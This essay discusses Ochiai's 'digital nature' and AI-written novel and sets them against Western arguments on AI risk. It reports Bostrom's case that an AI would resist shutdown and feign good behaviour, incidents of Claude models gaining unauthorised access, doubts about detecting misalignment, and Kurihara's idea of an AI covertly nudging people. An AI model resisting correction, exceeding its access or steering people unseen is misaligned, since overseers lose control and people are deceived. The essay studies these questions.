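The chooser's power depends on who draws up the list. If all hundred chairs are uncomfortable, choosing carefully won't help. If there are a million chairs, she will need another system to make a shortlist, and that system will have made most of the decision before she sees the shortlist.

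Speed is also a problem. In the same interview, Ochiai says one of his main research themes is a "high-speed, automatic cycle" between computer simulations and events in the physical world. A person who stops to compare results slows such a cycle down, so people will be tempted to automate her part too unless somebody has a strong reason to keep her there.

### The novel

Ochiai has tried out the division of work himself on a novel, 『すべては計算でできている』 ("Everything Is Made of Computation"), published on 18 September 2026. Its hero, Shinichi Miwa, a 29-year-old systems engineer, talks to an AI about jealousy, marriage, his parents and the death of someone important to him. The AI calls itself Negi, a rank of Shinto priest. The book treats humans as computing devices with brains and bodies. In an interview about it, Real Sound's *1文字も書いていない？* (2026) ("Not a single character written?"), Ochiai says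 that a language model wrote all of the text.

He first built a harness, the set of tools and rules a model works within, and a loop that set how the model repeated its steps. The first drafts were flat and had no literary novelty, so from February he also trained the model itself. Around July it suddenly improved, and he then rebuilt the harness to suit the new model.

The training data came to about 350 million characters of his own writing and speech, which he estimates would fill some 4,000 paperbacks. He had written about 300 million of them, including 20 million in posts on X and 25 million on note. Transcripts of interviews and conversations added about 30 million. He also retrieved files from his old student Mac, diaries from the social network mixi, and logs of messages and emails. His 250 or so academic papers were of little use because they follow a set form. Training on books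 alone, he says, produces only a parody of their author, and the prose got much better once he added private writing and speech.

This is the background to the interview's headline, which quotes him as saying that individuality doesn't come out unless a life has flavour (人生に味わいがないと個性が出ない). The experience partly supports him, since a model can hardly imitate quirks that its training data leaves out, and people show more of their quirks in messages to friends than in journal articles. However, he was changing both the data and the harness during the same months, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the private material. He also judged for himself whether the prose sounded good, and a blind comparison by readers would be better evidence.

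Choosing was only a small part of the work on the novel. Ochiai made a rule that he would never alter the text or tell the AI to fix a particular passage, because then not everything would be computation. An AI handled the revisions after the first draft, the afterword and the cover. But Ochiai accepted an editor's proposal for a novel, decided that the prose should above all have a pleasing texture, and judged the early drafts bad. He also selected the data and designed the process, and choosing what goes into a model is a powerful way to instruct it, even without editing its text.

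The drafts were all flat, so if he had only selected the best one, he would have published a flat book. He got a better book by changing the system that produced the drafts. Most people will not have the skill or time to do that, and very few have 4,000 paperbacks' worth of their own words to work with.

### Would a machine choose better?

A person judged the drafts of the novel. A model might have stopped at its first attempt and kept the flat drafts, or rated its own output above a human writer's better work. A system with these weaknesses would still need someone to choose for it.

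Even then, a model might not need people for the job Ochiai gives them, which is to choose between machine-made results. It could overrate itself compared with humans and still rank its own drafts sensibly.

It would also be unwise to base a permanent human role on weaknesses that developers have every reason to remove. People's judgement may get worse, too. Ochiai could tell that the early drafts were flat because he had been writing for years, and somebody who has only picked from finished results will have had less practice. When an interviewer for Dentsu-ho, apparently before 2020, asked whether digital technology really extends human abilities, he answered, "We're clearly degenerating", though he then qualified this with the condition that computers don't disappear.

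Even if machines became better judges than people, people could still enjoy things, and Ochiai gives enjoyment a large place. In *After Expo 2025* he imagines people using computers as casually as they eat sweets, drink tea or sing a song, and he expects universities to become places that awaken joy in culture. Better machines don't threaten this role, because nobody can enjoy something on another person's behalf, but the role doesn't give people much say in how society is run.

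People could also keep the final choice because the results affect them. A patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon knows far more about medicine, and voters don't need to know more about economics than the finance minister. This reason would hold however much AI improved. But it assumes that people's wishes are the ones that count, and Ochiai wants to move beyond the human-centred outlook that usually supports that assumption.

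His novel illustrates the difficulty. A model trained on 350 million characters of his own text might one day predict almost perfectly which draft he would prefer. He could then let the model choose and get the same book. If he still wanted to choose for himself, his best reason would be that the novel is his.

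## How do his views compare with Western arguments about the singularity and AI risk?

Ochiai expects people to choose among the things machines make, while the best-known Western writers on advanced AI ask whether people will still be able to choose anything. He doesn't mention the singularity in his 2017 column on what comes after ubiquitous computing, and he and Shimizu don't discuss it in their 2025 paper, so comparing him with particular Western writers is an interpretation.

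### Explosion and merger

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought human survival depended on building one soon.

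His argument also requires that improvement not get harder as fast as the machines get better. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by its resistance to improvement. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, effort rises with intelligence. Growth is then exponential if resistance stays constant, but only steady if resistance rises in step with effort. With steady growth, machines could keep improving themselves for decades without an explosion.

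Good's first steps no longer look remote. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, discusses how far AI models can take over AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

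Digital nature doesn't depend on any such moment, and it could arrive without a single ultraintelligent machine.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, is much closer to Ochiai. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he starts from a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that progress is exponential because each generation of technology supplies the tools for building the next. He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029, partly because researchers will have learned how the brain works. He predicts that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will then connect people to computers. The machine part of their thinking will keep growing while the biological part stays the same size, so most of their thinking will eventually be done by machines. He dates the singularity to 2045. In the final stage, intelligence spreads from the earth until the matter of the universe is used for computation.

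Kurzweil and Ochiai both expect people and machines to merge, and both think matter in general can compute. They differ over what happens to the person. Kurzweil describes the merged world as "still human", with people who have better memories, quicker minds and much longer lives. Ochiai doesn't promise a larger self because he doubts that there is a fixed self to enlarge. Each has had a model made from one person's writings. Kurzweil used his late father's papers, hoping to recover something of him. Ochiai used his own writings, and the result was a novel.

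This makes it easier for Kurzweil to explain why someone should want the merger. Ochiai can say that it will be a richer way to live or that it is coming anyway, but the fact that it is coming isn't a reason to want it.

### Machines with the wrong goals

Bostrom fears a system that is separate from people and has its own aims. He argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost anything, even making as many paper clips as possible. Almost any goal, from making paper clips to curing cancer, would give it reasons to avoid being switched off, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources, because these would help it succeed. While it was weak, it might behave well to avoid correction. If it then improved much faster than its rivals, nobody could stop it from using the resources people need to live. He concludes that people should work out how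 to control such a system before building one.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, explain why they expect a superhuman AI to have the wrong goals. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, and they don't know what the numbers represent. Evolution favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Training could likewise produce aims that match the developers' wishes only under training conditions. An AI system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend is called misaligned. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a misaligned superhuman system would have no particular use for people and could defeat them, and that its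 developers would get no second attempt. They therefore want an international ban on building superhuman AI.

Much depends on whether training would produce a system that pursues its odd aims consistently. People have plenty of odd aims and mostly get distracted from them. Distraction is not much of a safeguard with AI, because companies are trying hard to build agents that stick to long tasks.

| | How change arrives | What AI is | What would be a loss | What to do |
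|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | As a break | A machine people build | Failing to keep it docile | Build it soon and keep control |
| Kurzweil | As exponential growth leading to a break | An extension of people | Staying within biological limits | Merge with it and manage the dangers |
| Bostrom | Probably as a break | A separate agent | Extinction, or a future that wastes human potential | Solve the control problem first |
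| Yudkowsky and Soares | As a break, with no second try | A separate agent with alien aims | Everyone's death | Ban it by treaty |
| Ochiai | As a spread | Part of the environment | Managed uniformity | Build it and learn to live in it |

Ochiai's idea of a loss is the hardest to define. He called managed uniformity a "hell" in his dialogue with Ototake, but he doesn't discuss extinction in the works where he sets out digital nature. This omission doesn't mean he would accept extinction, since someone can doubt that she has a fixed self and still care very much whether everyone dies.

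### AGI and ecosystems

Ochiai and Shimizu come nearest to these arguments in a short passage on AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. They write that an AGI could, hypothetically, manage entire ecosystems through sensor networks, adjusting conditions almost in real time. They mostly report other people's hopes that this would help deal with climate change and fears that data-driven management would ignore local and indigenous knowledge. An AGI might also create forms of "nature" that ordinary physical limits rule out. They themselves ask whether simulating or transcending nature would detach people from the living planet they depend on.

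If an AGI ran a wetland by opening and closing its sluices, more water might suit the ducks but ruin a farmer's field, so somebody would have to tell the AGI how much each mattered. Ochiai and Shimizu worry that whoever did so would leave out the farmer. Their concern is a good one, but it differs from Bostrom's. They don't consider an AGI that pursues something its operators never asked for, or say who could take back control of the sluices.

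### Bears in the forest

AI could be part of the environment and still be an agent, just as a bear is part of a forest. Foxes and hares have shared ecosystems for a very long time without coming to want the same things. So even if Ochiai is right that people and AI will live in one ecosystem, their goals may still conflict.

AI systems already do things their developers don't want. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in security tests with some safeguards deliberately switched off, and a mistake in an outside company's set-up let them reach the internet. In a separate British test, Claude Mythos 5 was given internet access on purpose and took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment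 problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

None of this shows that the models wanted power, but it does support Yudkowsky and Soares's more modest claim that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. It also raises a difficulty for digital nature. In the first three incidents, a barrier between the test and the world failed, and there will be fewer such barriers as everything becomes more closely connected, as Ochiai hopes it will.

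Developers' assurances about more serious misalignment rest on thin evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in its models is very unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

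If limited ability is the main reason for the low risk, that reason weakens as models improve. Better measurement would help, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

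### Losing influence without an enemy

The economist's version of the problem may be more serious for Ochiai because it requires neither a sudden break nor a hostile machine. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call it gradual disempowerment in their 2025 paper of that name, meaning that humans lose influence over society as AI takes over its functions step by step.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them, and people lose the power to slow the change by refusing to take part. Economic and political losses reinforce each other, because those who profit from automated companies can buy political influence and use it to protect the companies. Each step can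 look sensible to whoever takes it, but people may end up unable to regain their influence, even if every machine does what its owner wants.

Ochiai's "AI+BI" society looks vulnerable to this. People living on a basic income would depend on a government that no longer needed their work, so they would gain little by striking. Pensioners have a great deal of political influence without working, but they live among workers who expect to retire one day and so have a reason to defend pensions.

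Satoshi Kurihara, a Keio University professor who has headed the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, gives an example of harm without malice in *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("What the AI Threat Argument Really Is, and the Coexistence of People and AI"). He describes share-trading programs that sell when prices drop sharply. Some also sell when they detect a burst of tweets about disasters or terrorism. Their sales lower prices, which triggers the other programs. The market can crash within moments even though every program has followed its rules. This is hard to test for in advance because the firms keep their rules secret from one another.

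Ochiai's best reply comes from the end of his paper with Shimizu. They criticise the illusion of "total dominion" over nature and prefer what some call "co-becoming", an interplay between computation, living organisms and human insight. They also want local people to help govern these systems from the start. Ochiai could say that people never completely controlled rivers or markets but still lived well with them, and that they need a share of influence more than supremacy. He could add that disempowerment comes from a few companies owning everything, a concentration of ownership he and Shimizu already oppose.

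I think the first half of this reply is right.

The second half is harder to rely on, because people need some leverage over a system to take part in governing it. An operator who doesn't need the local people can invite them to meetings and still ignore them. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose this leverage.

### Permanent human control

The British government has taken nearly the opposite position to Ochiai's. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham calls for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He fears a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, which is close to Good's explosion. He wants a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

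- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Under the first guardrail, people would have to do more than Ochiai expects of them. Someone who picks one of a hundred finished chairs has no way to stop the factory. Ochiai and Shimizu present the Taoist idea of *wu wei*, or non-action, as an alternative to top-down control, but an engineer who accepts that idea might still want a way to shut the system down.

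Burnham's principle would allow a handful of executives to control every AI system, since humans would still be in control, but most people would lose their influence. Burnham does say that elected governments should shape AI's future, but Ochiai and Shimizu are more explicit about the danger of corporate power. It is also unclear whether anyone can deliver the control Burnham wants. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that the government's AI Security Institute had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

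Kurihara noticed a version of this problem earlier. He points out that no engineer understands all the code in a modern operating system, and that AI will be more complex. He thinks the realistic solution is for AI to monitor other AI, and regrets that people will have less and less room to intervene.

### Does animism make AI less frightening?

Religion is a popular explanation for differences like the one between Ochiai and Burnham. In MIT Media Lab's *why westerners fear robots and the japanese do not*, Joi Ito recalls a Japanese professor arguing in the late 1980s that Shinto had helped Japan accept robots. Shinto is animist, meaning it finds spirits in things as well as people. (Ito calls it Japan's official national religion, which it has not been since 1945.) He also mentions the West's history of industrial-scale slavery. Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, notes that some anthropologists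 credit an "animist unconscious" that lets Japanese people attribute life to machines.

In Ipsos's 2024 AI Monitor, a poll in 32 countries, Japanese respondents were among the least likely to say that AI products made them nervous. But a national average can't show that religion is the reason.

Jay Allen (2026), in *Japan Doesn't Love AI As Much As You Think It Does*, says the theory that Shinto explains AI's popularity in Japan has "a stiff whiff of Orientalism". He points out that AI is popular in America too, and nobody explains that by Puritan ideas of good and evil. He reports that surveys show more mixed attitudes in Japan than the theory suggests, and cites a student who was appalled that her father had used ChatGPT to turn a family photo into a Ghibli-style picture. Her complaint is about taste and privacy, so it doesn't show a fear of AI. Allen also mentions a rival explanation,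 that Japanese children grow up with friendly robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon. Makoto Kureha, who has written a critique of "techno-animism", says its supporters treat it as a national advantage in building a society where people and machines coexist.

Animism doesn't obviously make machines less frightening, either. In medieval Japanese tales, old tools acquire spirits and take revenge on the owners who threw them away. Kurihara suggests that attributing a mind to a machine can increase fear. People see a robot vacuum cleaner or robot dog as having intentions, and then start to imagine that it might harm them.

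Japanese researchers disagree with one another too much for a shared religious background to fully explain their views. In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo regard the control of powerful technology as a serious problem and propose handing rule to a society of digital life forms so that life can last. Nishigaki thinks machines can't be autonomous the way living things are. Ochiai borrows animist imagery freely, but he came to digital nature through experiments with beads and ultrasound.

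Kurihara's hopes for AI show how someone can both fear and welcome it. In *人と AI の共生がもたらす社会変容* ("How Coexistence between People and AI Will Change Society"), he argues that people can't solve problems such as war and climate change alone, because what is good for a society often hurts individuals, and the politicians who must decide are individuals too. He suggests that an autonomous AI could propose the painful measures, and that people might learn to accept them after seeing it get smaller decisions right.

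Kurihara's model for AI is the Buddha in *Journey to the West*. The Monkey King flies to what he thinks is the end of the world, then finds that he has never left the Buddha's palm. Kurihara regrets that the Buddha revealed himself. He would like AI to watch over people unseen and nudge them occasionally, so that they believe they are solving their problems themselves. In the same article, he warns that an AI that rewrote its own goals could escape human control completely. If a hidden AI did this, people who didn't know it existed would be unlikely to notice.
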